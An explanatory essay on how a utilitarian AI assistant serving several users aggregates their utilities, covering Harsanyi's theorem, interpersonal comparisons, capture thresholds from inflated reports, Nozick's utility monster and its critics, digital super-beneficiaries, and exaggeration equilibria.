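# Utility monsters and inflated intensity claims when an AI assistant adds up its users' utilities

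## How an assistant adds up its users' utilities

A utilitarian assistant is an AI system that serves several people at once and chooses the option with the largest weighted sum of their utilities. A utility function is a set of numbers that represents one person's preferences over options and gambles. If one user's numbers are on a much larger scale than everyone else's, that user's preferences largely determine the choice. The large numbers may be accurate, as with the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imagined being that gains far more from resources than others lose by giving them up. They may also be wrong, either because the user overstates how much is at stake or because the assistant misjudges an honest user. The assistant can't easily tell these cases apart, since a person's preferences alone don't determine how large the numbers should be.

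Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe share such an assistant. It has to pick plan A, plan B or plan C, and their true utilities are these:

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Chloe | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum | 17 | 10 | 22 |

If a point in the table means the same for all three people, an assumption that will need some defending, C is best for the group. It is Chloe's favourite and a tolerable second choice for Ana and Ben, whereas A is Ben's worst plan and B is the worst for both Ana and Chloe.

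### What the numbers mean

The numbers describe choices among gambles. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences over gambles meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if maximising the expected value (the probability-weighted average) of some utility function. The economist John Harsanyi summarised the conditions in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Roughly, the person must be able to rank all prospects. If one prospect lies between two others, some gamble between those two must be exactly as good as it. Replacing one part of a gamble with something equally good must leave the whole gamble as good as before.

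Ana's utilities of 10 for plan A, 0 for B and 6 for C mean that she is indifferent between getting C for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B. Her choices determine only that 60%. Utilities of 100 for A, 0 for B and 60 for C would describe her just as well, and so would 25, 5 and 17, since 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 5 = 17. *Measure of Morality* (2025) states the general result that a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means it still represents the same preferences after being multiplied by any positive number and having any constant added. Its unit and its zero are therefore both arbitrary.

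Differences between one person's utilities are meaningful. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) interprets them through gambles, so that one difference is larger than another exactly when the person prefers a particular even-odds gamble to its counterpart. For Ana, the step from B up to C is 6 and the step from C up to A is 4, so she prefers C for certain to a coin flip between A and B. Every rescaling of Ana's numbers preserves this 6-to-4 ratio, but rescaling can change how her gains compare with Ben's losses. If her numbers are multiplied by ten, her gain from moving from C to A rises from 4 points to 40 while Ben's loss stays at 6, even though neither person's preferences have changed.

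### Harsanyi's theorem

Why add such numbers up at all? The best-known argument is the theorem in Harsanyi's 1955 paper. Applied to an assistant, it runs as follows. Suppose that each user maximises expected utility, that the assistant does too, and that the assistant respects the users' unanimous preferences. Then there are weights w₁, w₂, … such that the assistant maximises

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

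where uᵢ is a utility function for user i.

The strength of the conclusion depends on what "respects" means, and Pivato distinguishes three versions in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. If the assistant only has to be indifferent whenever all the users are, some weights may be zero or negative, so the condition would allow an assistant that worked against Ben. If it must also rank one gamble at least as high as another whenever every user does, no weight is negative. If, in addition, an improvement for one person that leaves everyone else indifferent always counts as an improvement, all the weights are positive.

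The mathematics is sound. Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but later authors supplied correct ones. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) also shows that an assistant that nearly meets the conditions nearly maximises a weighted sum. The disputes are about the premises and what the sum measures.

The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to AI design. (CEV, "coherent extrapolated volition", is a proposal that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want on reflection.) The post argues that a designer who rejects the weighted sum, perhaps to make room for equality, risks building an AI that chooses an option everyone thinks is worse than an available alternative. One reply to the post disputes the premise that the assistant itself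 maximises expected utility. Suppose two people want incompatible things and each has a fair claim. Flipping a coin may seem better than guaranteeing either person what they want. An expected-utility maximiser can never rank the coin flip above both of its outcomes, so someone who cares about this kind of fairness has a reason to reject the premise. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Stuart Russell's slides *Provably Beneficial AI* list a result for users who disagree, under which the weights shift towards whoever's predictions turn out to be correct.

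Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls raised a different objection, that utilities of this kind express only attitudes towards gambling, and that these attitudes have no moral significance. Harsanyi records this objection and rejects it. If Arrow and Rawls were right, the theorem would still hold as a statement about the form of the assistant's preferences, but W could not be read as total welfare.

### A weight and a scale do the same work

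The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so three assistants can satisfy every premise and still pick different plans. An assistant that gives all three users a weight of 1 picks plan C, one that gives Ana a weight of 3 picks plan A, and one that gives Ben a weight of 5 picks plan B.

Declaring that everyone has equal weight is not enough either, because rescaling a person's utilities has the same effect as changing their weight. If Ana's utilities are doubled to (20, 0, 12) and her weight is halved, her contribution to the sum is still (10, 0, 6). Designers could therefore set equal weights in good faith and still give Ana triple influence if her numbers arrive three times too large, just as if they had given her true utilities a weight of 3. The choice of zero point does not affect the comparison between options. Adding 100 to each of Ana's numbers changes the sums to 117, 110 and 122,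 and C is still ahead of A by 5. As Harsanyi puts it, utilitarianism has to compare different people's utility differences but never their utility levels.

The equivalence also works in the other direction. When a commenter on the forum post raised utility monsters, the reply was that the AI could multiply the monster's utility function by a small coefficient. The AI could do this, but someone has to choose the coefficient, and that choice is an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) notes that such comparisons enter Harsanyi's result through the weights.

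Economists have long doubted that anyone can compare utilities between people. William Stanley Jevons, in *The Theory of Political Economy*, remarked that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, and that nobody could ever discover the difference if the ratio was the same in all directions. "Every mind is thus inscrutable to every other mind," he wrote. A person's choices can't reveal such a difference, because multiplying all of that person's utilities by 1,000 leaves every choice the same.

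Harsanyi thought that economists and philosophers had greatly exaggerated the difficulty of comparing people's utilities. Someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert can usually form a view about which friend would enjoy it most. That view relies on imperfect guesses about how upbringing, education and experience shape what people enjoy, so it will sometimes be wrong, but that doesn't make it meaningless. His 1955 notes add the rule that if two people don't differ in any observable way, we have no grounds for supposing that one feels far more than the other. Yew-Kwang Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* also defends such comparisons, on commonsense, conceptual and practical grounds. Harsanyi conceded that some cases are hard, such as admirers of a very esoteric art form whose enjoyment an outsider cannot gauge. His rule helps an assistant when its users are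 alike, but it doesn't provide a number when they visibly differ.

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, attribute the missing weights to the lack of a common unit. A planner can set one by picking a shift of probabilities that everyone likes and counting it as one unit for each person, which fixes everyone's scale. But many shifts would work, and the weights depend on which one the planner picks.

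The three users show that this can change which plan wins, even when everyone wants the shift used to set the unit. Suppose a lottery will select the plan, and consider moving probability onto C, half of it from A and half from B. Per unit of probability moved, Ana gains 6 − 5 = 1, Ben gains 1 and Chloe gains 10 − 3.5 = 6.5. If their utilities are rescaled so that these three gains are equal, C still has the largest sum. Now suppose 45% of the probability comes from A and 55% from B. All three still like the shift, with Ana gaining 1.5, Ben 0.5 and Chloe 6.85. Rescaling to make these gains equal increases Ben's utilities relative to the others', and plan B wins by 20 to about 17.5.

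Caradonna and Raines do not claim that their units capture what people really feel, and where several units are possible, they leave the choice to further economic or ethical considerations. Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst who built group utility functions from individual ones, also left a judgment open. His construction explicitly requires interpersonal comparisons, so he discussed who should make them. For a shared assistant, the candidates are its designers, its users and the assistant itself.

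### What the assistant gets to see

So far we have assumed that the assistant knows its users' utilities. A real assistant sees only what its users do and report. Researchers model this with *assistance games*. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) defines the version with one person as a game in which a robot and a human take turns acting in a shared environment. Both work towards what the human wants, but at first only the human knows what that is, so the robot has to learn it from the human's actions.

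*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extended the model to a machine that acts for several people, its principals. Each has a private reward function, and the machine tries to maximise some aggregate of these, such as their sum or the reward of the worst-off person. In one procedure the paper describes, the machine observes each person's behaviour, estimates that person's rewards from it, combines the estimates, and then does whatever maximises the total.

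The arbitrary unit enters when the machine estimates each person's utilities. Tripling all of Ana's utilities leaves her preferences unchanged, so her behaviour can reveal the size of her numbers only if the machine makes a further assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Boltzmann choice model, in which people choose better options more often, and the odds of choosing the better of two options grow exponentially with the difference in utility. Fickinger and colleagues use this model in part of their analysis, where they also fix the unit by stipulating that each person's rewards over all the options add up to 1.

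Adding users also changes the game. A machine with one user shares that user's goal, but with several users, each pursues their own utility while the machine pursues the sum. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* that the game is then no longer fully cooperative. A user may therefore do better by misleading the machine.

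*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against using aggregated preferences as the target for AI systems with several principals, which it treats as the standard approach. It proposes that such systems follow norms that the affected people negotiate for the system's particular role. An assistant following these norms wouldn't need to add up its users' utilities, but people negotiating a norm for dividing scarce help would presumably still argue about who needs it more.

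### The capture threshold

*Intensity* is how much a person gains or loses between two options, on a scale meant to be comparable across people. *Capture* occurs when one user's recorded intensity makes the assistant choose against the summed true interests of all users. The *scale factor* k is how many times larger a user's recorded utilities are than they should be. If the assistant gives everyone a weight of 1 and has the other users' utilities right, how large does k have to be for capture to occur?

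Ana would like A instead of C. The move gains her 10 − 6 = 4, which the assistant records as 4k. It costs Ben 6 and Chloe 3, so 9 between them. The assistant switches to A once 4k is larger than 9, that is, once k passes 2.25. In general the capture threshold is

k* = (the others' total loss) ÷ (the user's own gain)

with both quantities in true utilities. To check, let k = 3. Ana's record then reads (30, 0, 18), and the sums are 37 for A, 10 for B and 34 for C. The assistant picks A, and the group gets a true total of 17 when it could have had 22.

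The threshold differs from user to user. Ben gains 4 from a move to B, but Ana loses 6 and Chloe loses 10, so his k* is 16 ÷ 4 = 4, and the threefold inflation that works for Ana is not enough for him. Chloe already has her favourite, so she has no need to inflate. With more plans, a user's option has to beat every rival, so k* is the highest of the resulting ratios.

There is another way to write the formula. The others' loss equals the user's own gain plus the drop in the true total, so

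k* = 1 + (drop in the true total) ÷ (the user's own gain)

which for Ana is 1 + 5 ÷ 4. When two options are nearly tied, then, k* is barely above 1, and a slight error of scale tips the choice. But such an error also does little damage. Turned around, the formula says that a user with scale factor k can cost the group at most (k − 1) times their own true gain in any one decision. At k = 3 that is 8 points for Ana, and the actual cost is 5. A large loss takes a large k, a user with a lot to gain, or many small captures in a row.

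Each additional person who loses from the move to A raises the k Ana needs by that person's loss divided by Ana's gain. If ten people exactly like Chloe took her place, the others would lose 6 + 30 = 36, and Ana's threshold would rise to 9. With a hundred, it would be 76.5. This protects a large group against mild inflation but not against unlimited inflation, since for any finite group some k is large enough. Users who share Ana's tastes lower the threshold, because the formula counts the others' *net* loss. If a fourth user with Ana's tastes and an accurate record joined the original three, the net loss would fall from 9 to 5 and k* to 1.25.

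Only the ratio between users' scales matters. If the assistant triples everybody's numbers, its choice stays the same. But if it records Ana's numbers correctly and Ben's and Chloe's at a third of their true scale, plan A totals about 12.3 and plan C about 11.3, so Ana gets plan A even though her own numbers aren't inflated.

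## Nozick's utility monster and the replies to it

A user whose recorded utilities are much larger than everyone else's may have an accurate record. The extreme case is the utility monster of Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick complained that utilitarianism would have us all "sacrificed in the monster's maw". The argument goes like this:

1. The right distribution of resources is the one with the largest total utility.
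2. There could be a being that always gains more from a resource than anyone else loses by giving it up, however much it already has.
3. If such a being existed, everyone else would have to give it everything.
4. That is unacceptable, so the largest total can't be what makes a distribution right.

The passage belongs to a discussion of what a state may do to its citizens. Nozick held that people are separate beings and that nobody may impose suffering on one person merely to spare another greater suffering. His objection therefore applies to small transfers as well as large ones, if the only reason for them is that the recipient gets more out of the resource. The monster is a vivid example because everything is transferred to it, but whether everything really would be depends on more than how intensely it feels.

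### How much the monster takes

Suppose an assistant has 100 units of some resource to divide among 20 people. Nineteen of them are alike. The twentieth has a multiplier of m = 10, which means that any given amount of the resource produces ten times as much utility in that person as in anyone else. An equal division would give everybody 5 units. The division with the largest total depends on how quickly the benefit of extra units tails off:

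| Utility from x units | The twentieth person gets | Each other person gets |
|---|---|---|
| m·x | 100 | 0 |
| m√x | 84 | 0.84 |
| m·ln x | 34 | 3.4 |
| −m/x | 14 | 4.5 |

When returns diminish, total utility is largest when a little more of the resource would add the same utility whoever received it. Otherwise the assistant could raise the total by moving some from one person to another. With m√x, extra resource adds utility at the rate m/(2√x), so the rates are equal when the twentieth person has m² = 100 times as much as each of the others. That person's share is 100/(100 + 19), or about 84%. With m·ln x, the rate is m/x, so the twentieth person gets only 10 times as much as each of the others, and the share is 10/29, or about 34%.

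In the linear case, a multiplier of 1.01 would have had the same effect as 10, since every unit still adds most to the total when it goes to the same person. In the logarithmic case, that person needs a multiplier of 100 to reach 84%.

A being can take nearly everything even without a large multiplier. *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters* (Barta, 2021) sorts monsters by the shape of their utility curves, and one type gains at a low rate that never declines. Suppose the nineteen ordinary people have utility √x and the twentieth gains a steady 0.25 per unit. Maximizing total utility means giving to the ordinary people first, until each has 4 units and their marginal gain has fallen to 0.25. Everything after that goes to the twentieth person, who gets 24 units out of 100 but 924 out of 1,000, while the others still have 4 each.

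So Nozick's argument depends on a being whose gains stay larger than other people's at every level of consumption. That is a strong assumption for most of what people consume. The assumption matters less when the assistant chooses between whole plans, because the assistant can't give Ana 84% of plan A. If her interest in A outweighs what the others lose, she gets all of it.

### Could anyone gain that much?

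Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), called Nozick's monster "a deep impossibility". If several billion people were living on starvation rations, a small part of the monster's resources would relieve an enormous amount of misery. Total utility would therefore favour the monster only if its life were millions of times as good as any life we know. Parfit thought we can't imagine such a life even dimly. If he was right, our reaction to the story is poor evidence against utilitarianism.

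One answer is that a utility monster doesn't need to have a good life. If we subtract 200 from the twentieth person's utility at every level of consumption, the best division stays the same. With the m√x curve, that person's utility is now about −108, and each of the others has about 0.9. The twentieth person is now the worst off but still gets 84 of the 100 units, because the division depends on how strongly each person's utility responds to resources.

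This answers Parfit's point about how good the monster's life must be, but a version of his difficulty remains. If giving one being what billions of people have raises the total, that being must gain more than those people lose combined. Its best condition must then be enormously better than its worst, wherever the zero lies, and that is hard to imagine too.

A utility monster is much easier to imagine in a small group. If plan A would relieve Ana of serious pain, her utilities could easily be three times as large as those in the original table, which is enough to give A the largest true sum. Parfit's reply has little force against a monster of this size, because Ana can change a choice among three people without having a life a million times better than Chloe's.

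Barta's more general answer to Parfit is that a moral theory must have acceptable implications for possible beings as well as actual ones. He adds that people may one day build sentient machines that fit Nozick's description. Parfit thought another kind of monster was easy to imagine. A vast population of people with very poor lives could have more total happiness than a smaller population with excellent lives, because there are so many of them.

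### A monster that starts in agony

In *Negative Utility Monsters*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell agrees with Parfit that there is probably a limit to how good a life can be. To support this, he imagines that you can have either fifty more good years for certain or a coin flip between a hundred more good years and instant death. Taking the coin flip seems foolish, even if you wouldn't become frail with age. This suggests a hundred extra years are worth less than twice as much as fifty, perhaps because the projects that matter most to us fit into a normal lifespan. A monster therefore can't accumulate unlimited well-being just by living happily for a very long time.

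Suffering seems different, because it's hard to believe that further agony stops mattering once there has been enough of it. Chappell therefore imagines a negative utility monster, which is extremely long-lived, can't die, and suffers intensely at every moment. Suppose we find some resources that belong to nobody, and any amount that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this being a year of torture. Utilitarianism implies that we should give it all of them, which Chappell finds very plausible. If he is right, it isn't absurd for one individual's interests to outweigh everybody else's.

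Chappell then considers a harder case, in which the resources belong to people who will die without them. No future generations are coming, so humanity can either enjoy a few last years or end early to relieve the being's remaining suffering. Chappell grants that the utilitarian verdict is much less obvious here, but he still defends it, suggesting that resistance to it may be a bias towards those who happened to start out with the resources.

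Chappell suggests two explanations for why Nozick's original monster seems so much worse. We may fail to imagine a being whose gains really are that large, and instead picture a fairly happy creature becoming slightly happier at everyone's expense, which utilitarians would also condemn. For readers who insist that they can imagine such a being, he offers the prioritarian idea that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

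A referee gave Chappell a case in which helping the neediest conflicts with helping the most people. The monster is at −220 and nine other people are each at −200. There are ten doses of relief, and each is worth 2 points to the monster or 1 point to anyone else. Giving the monster all ten raises it to −200, level with the others, and relieves 20 points of suffering. Giving everyone one dose leaves the monster at −218 and the others at −199, which relieves only 11 points. Some people still prefer to spread the doses. Chappell disagrees because equal treatment seems unfair when needs are unequal, but he grants that he may be wrong.

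Chappell sets aside objections about rights and how much morality can demand. That limits what his case can show against Nozick, whose objection to utilitarianism was largely about rights. Someone can agree to give the unowned pile to the suffering being and still deny that anyone may take food from its owner for the same purpose.

### Does the comparison mean anything?

Another reply is to deny that one being's gain can be larger than another's. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Daniel Hausman (1995) examines the view that a person's welfare is the extent to which the world matches their preferences. If utility records only the order of those preferences, the monster makes no sense, because the numbers don't measure the size of any gain, even within one life.

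The utilities an assistant adds up give more than a ranking, since choices among gambles fix the relative size of a person's gains. According to Hausman, this helps to compare people only if the utilities have an upper and a lower limit. Without limits, everyone is infinitely far from the top and bottom of their own scale, so we can't tell who is further up. With limits, he thinks there is exactly one correct way to compare people, the zero-one rule, which assigns 1 to the top of each person's ranking and 0 to the bottom. He argues that two people at the very bottom of their rankings have no satisfaction of their preferences, so neither can have less of it than the other. Most others who have proposed the rule argue for it on grounds of fairness.

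Under the zero-one rule nobody can gain more than 1 in a lifetime, which rules out Nozick's unlimited monster but not smaller ones. Someone who moves from 0.1 to 0.9 still outweighs seven people who each lose 0.1.

Hausman doesn't recommend the rule as a measure of welfare. One odd result is that people who are good at imagining bliss count as worse off, because their actual lives fall further short of the top of their scale. In a forum discussion of the article, one participant objected that the rule would count a bacterium's move from its worst state to its best as equal to a human's. Hausman takes such conflicts with our ordinary judgments as evidence that welfare isn't preference satisfaction. But if welfare is something else, a utility monster could still have more of it than others do.

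In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a critical note on Hausman's article, Ruth Weintraub argues that he fails to show that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare people's utilities. She also questions his assumption that we must give up any account of welfare that doesn't allow ethically acceptable comparisons. She argues that this assumption, if correct, would also count against other plausible accounts of the good.

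Christian List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, accepts that observation alone can't settle such comparisons but denies that this makes them impossible. He compares the problem to translation. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that incompatible translations of a language could fit everything its speakers say and do, yet people translate successfully by relying on long-standing conventions. Similarly, we could get a scale for comparing utilities by giving certain conditions the same moral significance for everyone, or by assuming a fixed link between utility and something observable.

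Under List's solution, someone must still decide which conditions or observable signs to use. Enjoyment is one option, but Dworkin (1981) points out in *What Is Equality?* that people care about it to different degrees. Two scholars may both value creative work, but one may be willing to give up far more pleasure for it. Comparing them by pleasure alone would misrepresent what matters to that scholar.

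Utilitarians can't dismiss the monster by claiming that comparisons of utility between people are meaningless and then go on adding up people's utilities. If no gain is larger or smaller than another person's loss, there is no total to maximise, and the assistant has no reason to pick plan C for Ana, Ben and Chloe either.

### Giving the monster a small weight

In the example with 20 people, the small coefficient proposed in the forum discussion of *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* has the intended effect, since a weight of 1/10 gives everyone 5 units. But with the m√x curve, it also lowers the true total from about 109 to 65.

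A utilitarian needs a reason to accept that loss. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply one, since it allows any positive weights. If the multiplier of 10 is real, a weight of 1/10 makes a given amount of pain count a tenth as much in the monster as in anyone else. Someone who accepts this has stopped counting everyone's interests equally, which is close to conceding Nozick's point.

The assistant also needs a rule for deciding whose utilities to shrink. If it divides everyone's utilities by their multiplier, it ignores the monster's extra intensity, but also Ana's when she really is in pain. If it shrinks only some people's, someone again has to choose the coefficients, and the monster will presumably want to influence who that is.

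### People who live longer

Nozick's utility monster is imaginary, but some real people gain more than others from the same resources. One reason is that they live longer and so have more years to use them.

Suppose some people live for one period and others live for K periods, where K is more than 1. Everyone has the same utility function U within a period, with diminishing returns. A long-lived person who spreads x units of a resource evenly over their life gets a lifetime utility of K·U(x/K). A little more of the resource adds utility at the rate U′(x/K) for that person and U′(x) for a short-lived person who also has x units. The long-lived person's rate is higher because they have less to spend in each period.

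The total is therefore largest when everyone has the same amount per period, so each long-lived person gets K times as much as each short-lived person. If there are X units to divide, each short-lived person gets X/(N + OK), compared with X/(N + O) under an equal division.

Whether the long-lived are a collective monster depends on how little they must leave for the others to deserve the name. Say that they qualify if each short-lived person gets at most a fraction S of an equal share. Then they qualify when

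K ≥ 1/S + (1/S − 1) × N/O

The median age at death in Australia is about 84 for women and 78 for men. If we split the population at the median, the longer-lived half lives roughly 40% longer, so K is 1.4. The shorter-lived half then gets about 83% of an equal share, which few people would call monstrous. For their share to fall to 10%, the longer-lived half would have to live 19 times as long.

A single long-lived person has much less effect in a large population. Someone who lives ten times as long as each of 19 others gets 34% of the resources, the same share as in the logarithmic example above, but among a million people the same person would take almost nothing from each of the others.

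The model probably overstates the effect, because it adds up utility over a lifetime. If Chappell is right that a second fifty years are worth less than the first, long-lived people's claims are weaker than K implies. But Nozick's objection applies even if the effect is small, because resources still go from people who die early to people who die late, solely because the second group gets more out of them.

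### Digital minds

Much larger differences would be possible if some computer programs had minds. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They prefer it to "utility monster", which they regard as pejorative. They describe nine ways in which a digital mind could become one:

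| Route | How it could raise well-being per unit of resource |
|---|---|
| Reproduction | Copying software is fast, so a few minds could become an enormous population |
| Cost of living | Hardware could cost less to run than a human body, and virtual goods less than physical ones |
| Subjective speed | A mind on fast hardware could live through thousands of years in one calendar year |
| Hedonic skew | Designers could remove boredom and much pain, so that pleasure fills more of the mind's time |
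| Hedonic range | A mind could feel pleasures more intense than a human brain can produce |
| Inexpensive preferences | A mind could want things that cost almost nothing, such as one press of a red button |
| Preference strength | A mind could want things more strongly than any human does |
| Objective goods | A mind could have far more knowledge, achievement, friendship or virtue |
| Mind size | Well-being may rise faster or slower than the cost of a mind as it grows, so human size is unlikely to be the most efficient |

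Some of these depend on a particular theory of well-being. Preference strength, for instance, doesn't matter to someone who thinks that only pleasure counts. It also raises the problem of the missing common unit, as Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge. Needing fewer resources to live matters on almost any view. Shulman and Bostrom ask us to suppose that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which would mean 120 months of digital life for each month of human life.

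The argument for hedonic range comes from evolution. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing by staying in a fire for a few moments, but no single meal or mating adds nearly as much to those chances per second. Natural selection therefore favored extreme pains more than extreme pleasures. Designers would not face this pressure, and could perhaps build a mind whose pleasures are as intense as our worst torments.

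Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably built machine could be conscious and argue about what would then be possible. They don't show that such minds exist. Their case is strongest as a reply to Parfit, because it describes mechanisms by which a being or a population could gain enormously from resources, whereas Nozick only stipulated that a being did. The routes can also combine, though only one has to work for the conclusion to hold.

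Shulman and Bostrom argue that rejecting utilitarianism doesn't make the problem go away. Suppose a government pays everyone an equal basic income, and digital minds that copy themselves have as good a claim to it as humans do. The money would soon run out, or the payment would fall below what a human needs to live. This could happen without violating anyone's rights. A being might also have a stronger claim without gaining more than others, if its higher moral status made its interests count for more. Shulman and Bostrom call such a being a "super-patient". Its interests would have a weight above 1, the reverse of the forum's coefficient.

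Shulman and Bostrom's compromise gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. In total utility, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. For humans, it might be more than 90% as good as having everything themselves, because Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to make the world astronomically rich and the benefits of wealth to humans to level off long before that point. The compromise depends on that wealth, so an assistant dividing one afternoon among its users could not give one user nearly all of it and keep the rest happy with a fraction of a percent. Shulman and Bostrom think the harder problem is keeping either side from overriding the arrangement later.

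### Strong preferences and weak claims

So far the question has been whether one person really gains more than others lose. Some philosophers deny that the answer, even if everyone knew it, would settle who should get the resource.

Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, distinguishes subjective standards, which compare people's claims using only their own preferences, from objective standards, which don't. A man might want to build a monument to his god so much that he would go without a decent diet to do it. Scanlon argues that this doesn't give him as strong a claim on other people's help with the monument as he would have on their help with getting enough to eat. In such cases we seem to use an objective standard that treats food as more urgent than monuments. Scanlon admits that the reasons for using it seem inconclusive and possibly circular.

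A utilitarian who counts pleasure and suffering could agree about the monument, because hunger usually hurts more than the absence of a monument, but one who counts preferences can't give that reason. The monument builder is a hard case for an assistant that measures intensity by what users would sacrifice, because he is sincerely willing to go hungry.

Dworkin is concerned with how people come to want expensive things. His article opens with a wealthy man dividing his estate among his children, one of whom is blind and another a playboy with expensive tastes. If the aim is to make the children equally well off, both of these may need extra money, but the playboy's claim seems much weaker. Such a claim seems weaker still when someone cultivates an expensive taste on purpose, as in a case Dworkin discusses later. That person then needs more money than before to be as well off as other people,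 and it is unclear why everyone else should pay for it.

This is an argument against equalising welfare, whereas a utilitarian assistant maximises total welfare. Kaplow (2006) notes in *Choosing Expensive Tastes* that if an expensive taste makes a person get less out of each extra dollar, a utilitarian will give that person less money. If a utilitarian divides 100 units among 20 people with utility √x, and one of them acquires a taste that halves the benefit of everything they consume, that person's share falls from 5 units to 1.3. Anyone who foresaw this would have a reason to cultivate cheap tastes, and if everyone did so, everyone could be better off.

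Kaplow's answer works when the new taste lowers the benefit of extra resources, but some tastes make people miserable without luxuries and also raise the benefit they get from more of them. Suppose one of the 20 people changes their utility from √x to 2√x − 5. With the old share of 5 units, their utility would drop from 2.2 to −0.5. But extra units now benefit them twice as much, so the assistant raises their share to 17.4 units and their utility ends up at 3.3. The other 19 people each drop from 5 units to 4.3, and the group's total utility falls from 44.7 to 43.0. Weighing true intensities correctly doesn't prevent the person from gaining at the others' expense, because their intensities really did change and they never had to lie.

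### Real monsters and false ones

Earlier, tripling Ana's recorded utilities made plan A beat plan C by 37 to 34. Her record would look the same if she really cared three times as much.

If the record is accurate, Ana's scale factor is k = 1 and no capture has occurred. Picking C would give the group 3 fewer points of real utility. Nozick might object to what Ben has to give up, and Scanlon might ask what Ana wants plan A for. Both objections would be to the moral theory, so better measurement wouldn't answer them.

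If the record is inflated, plan A leaves the group 5 points worse off, as before. A utilitarian objects to this as strongly as anyone, because the assistant measured utility wrongly and so failed by its own standard.

A real monster therefore tests the moral theory, while a false one tests the measurement, though the assistant can have the same record in both cases. A defence that shrinks large numbers chooses plan C for the group either way. Compared with taking Ana's record at face value, this gains 5 points when the record is inflated and loses 3 when it is accurate. With these numbers, a utilitarian assistant should take the record at face value only if the probability that it is accurate is above 5/8.

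## Users who overstate how much they care

How often a large record is accurate depends partly on how much users gain by inflating it. Ana gains 4 points by reporting her utilities at more than 2.25 times their true size. She loses nothing by exaggerating as long as users give up nothing to make a report and nobody can check it.

Ana doesn't need to know where the capture threshold lies. Suppose the assistant picks plan x when she multiplies her utilities by a, and plan y when she multiplies them by a larger number b, with everyone else's reports unchanged. Let u be her true utility for a plan and r the total that the others report for it. The assistant picks the largest sum each time, so

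a·u(x) + r(x) ≥ a·u(y) + r(y)

b·u(y) + r(y) ≥ b·u(x) + r(x)

Adding the two lines and cancelling the r terms gives (b − a)(u(y) − u(x)) ≥ 0, so y is at least as good for Ana as x. A larger multiplier never hurts her as long as the others' reports stay fixed, so she may as well use 3,000 if she isn't sure that 3 is enough.

### How the others answer

The others' reports may not stay fixed for long. Plan A is worth nothing to Ben, and he can multiply too. Suppose the three take turns, and each chooses a multiplier just large enough to get their favourite plan:

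| Latest move | Multipliers (Ana, Ben, Chloe) | Recorded sums (A, B, C) | Choice | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 1, 1, 1 | 17, 10, 22 | C | 22 |
| Ana goes to 3 | 3, 1, 1 | 37, 10, 34 | A | 17 |
| Ben goes to 8 | 3, 8, 1 | 37, 80, 76 | B | 10 |
| Chloe goes to 2 | 3, 8, 2 | 44, 80, 86 | C | 22 |
| Ana goes to 14 | 14, 8, 2 | 154, 80, 152 | A | 17 |

To get plan B back, Ben now needs a multiplier above 26, whereas anything above 7 was enough the first time. The escalation can continue indefinitely because the three users have different favourites, so whichever plan the assistant picks, two of them can still get something better by raising their numbers.

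A limit on the multiplier would stop the escalation. If the limit were 10 and everybody used it, the sums for plans A, B and C would be 170, 100 and 220, and the assistant would pick C, as it did when everyone was honest. But if Ana and Chloe go to 10 while Ben reports his true utilities, the sums are 170, 10 and 166, and the assistant picks A. Ben then has to exaggerate too to get C, the compromise he would have had if everyone had been honest.

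### Exaggeration up to a limit

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, worked out what happens in a related game when everyone exaggerates within a limit. Each player has a target, such as a preferred room temperature, and reports a number within an allowed range. The mechanism takes a weighted average of the reports, and a player's loss is the squared distance between that average and their target. The researchers looked for the sets of reports that form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only their own report.

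Such an equilibrium always exists. If all the targets differ, at most one player's report lies strictly inside the range, and the others are at one end or the other. This is because a player who can still move in both directions will do so until the average equals their target, and the average can't equal two different targets at once.

Suppose three people share an office and want it at 16, 17 and 18 degrees. Each can request any temperature from 15 to 25, and the thermostat is set to the average. Honest requests would give 17. In equilibrium, the two people who want it coolest both ask for 15, the third asks for 24, and the office settles at 18. The third person gets the temperature they want because the range leaves much more room to exaggerate upwards than downwards. The sum of the squared differences between the office temperature and what each person wants rises from 2 to 5.

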